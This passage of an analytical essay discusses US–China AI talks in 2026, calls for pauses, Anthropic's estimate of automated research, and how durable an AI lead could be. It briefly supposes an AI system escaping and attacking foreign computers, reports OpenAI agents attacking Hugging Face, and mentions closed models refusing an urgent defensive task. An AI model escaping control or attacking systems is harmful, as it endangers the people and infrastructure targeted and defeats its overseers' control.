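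Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. He also said the agreement had nothing to do with the two countries' competition over AI, and that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Three days before the meeting, the US government had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

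According to VOA, the military understanding appeared in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would check compliance. The understanding limits how armies may use AI but leaves both countries free to make AI as capable as they can. An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American system escaped and attacked Chinese computers, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident. But China would learn little from the warning about how close the system's owner was to the self-improvement threshold.

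The talks could become the first of many small steps toward verification, which is roughly what Amodei proposed to the Security Council. He wanted to start with bans that every country could accept, then build ways for governments to check on each other. But China and the United States were also building rival groups. In July, China launched an AI organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. In November, the United States and nine partners agreed to protect their AI supply chains.

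Neither Trump nor Xi publicly favored a slowdown. Trump said in September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. In Shenzhen he opposed anything that would "control and stifle" it. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, which is compatible with developing it quickly. American officials who are confident of winning an open race and do not fear losing control of their AI would have reason to reject a limit even without reasoning about the last round.

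None of the pledges, accords or talks of 2026 set a binding mutual limit on AI capabilities or the speed of AI development. The training pauses followed incidents, were mostly short and did not depend on what rivals did. The year therefore provides no example of mutual restraint unraveling and no test of how long such restraint could last.

As automated research seemed to come closer, more developers publicly asked for restraint, the opposite of what unraveling would suggest. Amodei expected powerful AI sooner than Hassabis did, and he became one of the most prominent supporters of pacing. On November 22 Alexandr Wang, who had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy* and was now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people might lose control of AI far more intelligent than themselves. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared it and called for an urgent pause,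 VOA reported. This pattern fits the models in which fear of a shared disaster grows along with the prize. But a developer gives up very little by calling for everyone to slow down, and Anthropic had withdrawn its own pledge to pause a few months before it began asking for a collective one.

### How near the threshold looks

Anthropic has published an estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research in August 2026, with people supervising the work, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the estimate may be too high or too low. The company also found no sustained doubling of its pace of development.

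AI can automate a large share of research while speeding it up only modestly, because the remaining work still takes time. If the 26% refers to the time that people would have needed, and Claude now does this part instantly, the other 74% takes as long as before and research runs 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times, as fast. AI would have to do half of the work to double the pace, and 90% to make it ten times as fast. The calculation assumes that researchers must finish each task before starting the next, and that they do not use the time they save to try more ideas. A company can likewise let AI write more than 80% of its code without moving five times as fast, because researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for results and decide what they mean.

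However, the share rose quickly between February and August. If it grew by another 25 percentage points in the next six months, it would pass one half in early 2027. Two measurements are a poor basis for a forecast, and the last part of the work may be the hardest to automate. But if automation did continue, most of the acceleration would come late. Going from 80% to 90% would double the pace, while going from zero to 26% raises it by only about a third. Developers could watch the share rise steadily for a year and still be surprised by how much the pace jumps at the end.

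If every company published a reliable measure of automated research, rivals could all see the threshold approaching, and their estimates of the last round's date would converge. That would help evaluators and governments prepare, but it would also give rivals some of the common knowledge that backward induction requires. Anthropic's figure cannot do much of either yet, because it covers only one company, outsiders cannot repeat the ratings, and nobody has shown which percentage would amount to the self-improvement threshold.

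### How lasting a lead would be

A faster pace makes a lead permanent only if each advance keeps speeding up the next. Each generation of AI may speed up research, but the next improvement may also be harder to find. Suppose the first generation takes twelve months to develop, and each generation makes research 50% faster. If each new generation requires 25% more work than the last, the second takes ten months, the third just over eight, and the sixth less than five. A six-month lead, at first worth half a generation, is then worth more than a whole one. If each generation instead requires 80% more work than the last, the sixth takes about thirty months. The same lead is then worth only a fifth of a generation, so the laggard has little to fear from it.

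The value of winning is therefore sensitive to small differences in a quantity that nobody has measured well. A developer that believes in the first case thinks winning is worth breaking an agreement, while one that believes in the second expects to gain much less from cheating and to face its rivals again.

Evidence about current leads in AI is mixed. Axios reported that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were closing the gap with the best American ones. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Delangue's team tried to use closed American models for defense, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the team used an open Chinese model instead. The episode shows that an open model was good enough for one urgent task. It is weak evidence about which side had the more capable AI, because the American models refused the task rather than failing at it.

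China is further behind in chips. Bessent said China was probably "many years behind," and that the most advanced American chip it could buy with a license was Nvidia's H200, which is not the company's best. He was defending his government's export controls, so he had reason to stress their success. But if he is right, copying models may not be enough to keep up after the threshold. By the AI Futures Project's estimate of how computing power affects an intelligence explosion, a rival that had stolen every algorithm but had a tenth of the leader's computing power would progress about a fifth as fast as the leader, and would fall further behind each month.

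Comparisons between released models may also understate how far ahead the leading company is. It could keep its most capable system for its own research and sell an older one, and rivals would then measure themselves against the older model. The gap would look small for as long as the leader hid its best system, so rivals would see little reason to worry when they most needed a warning.
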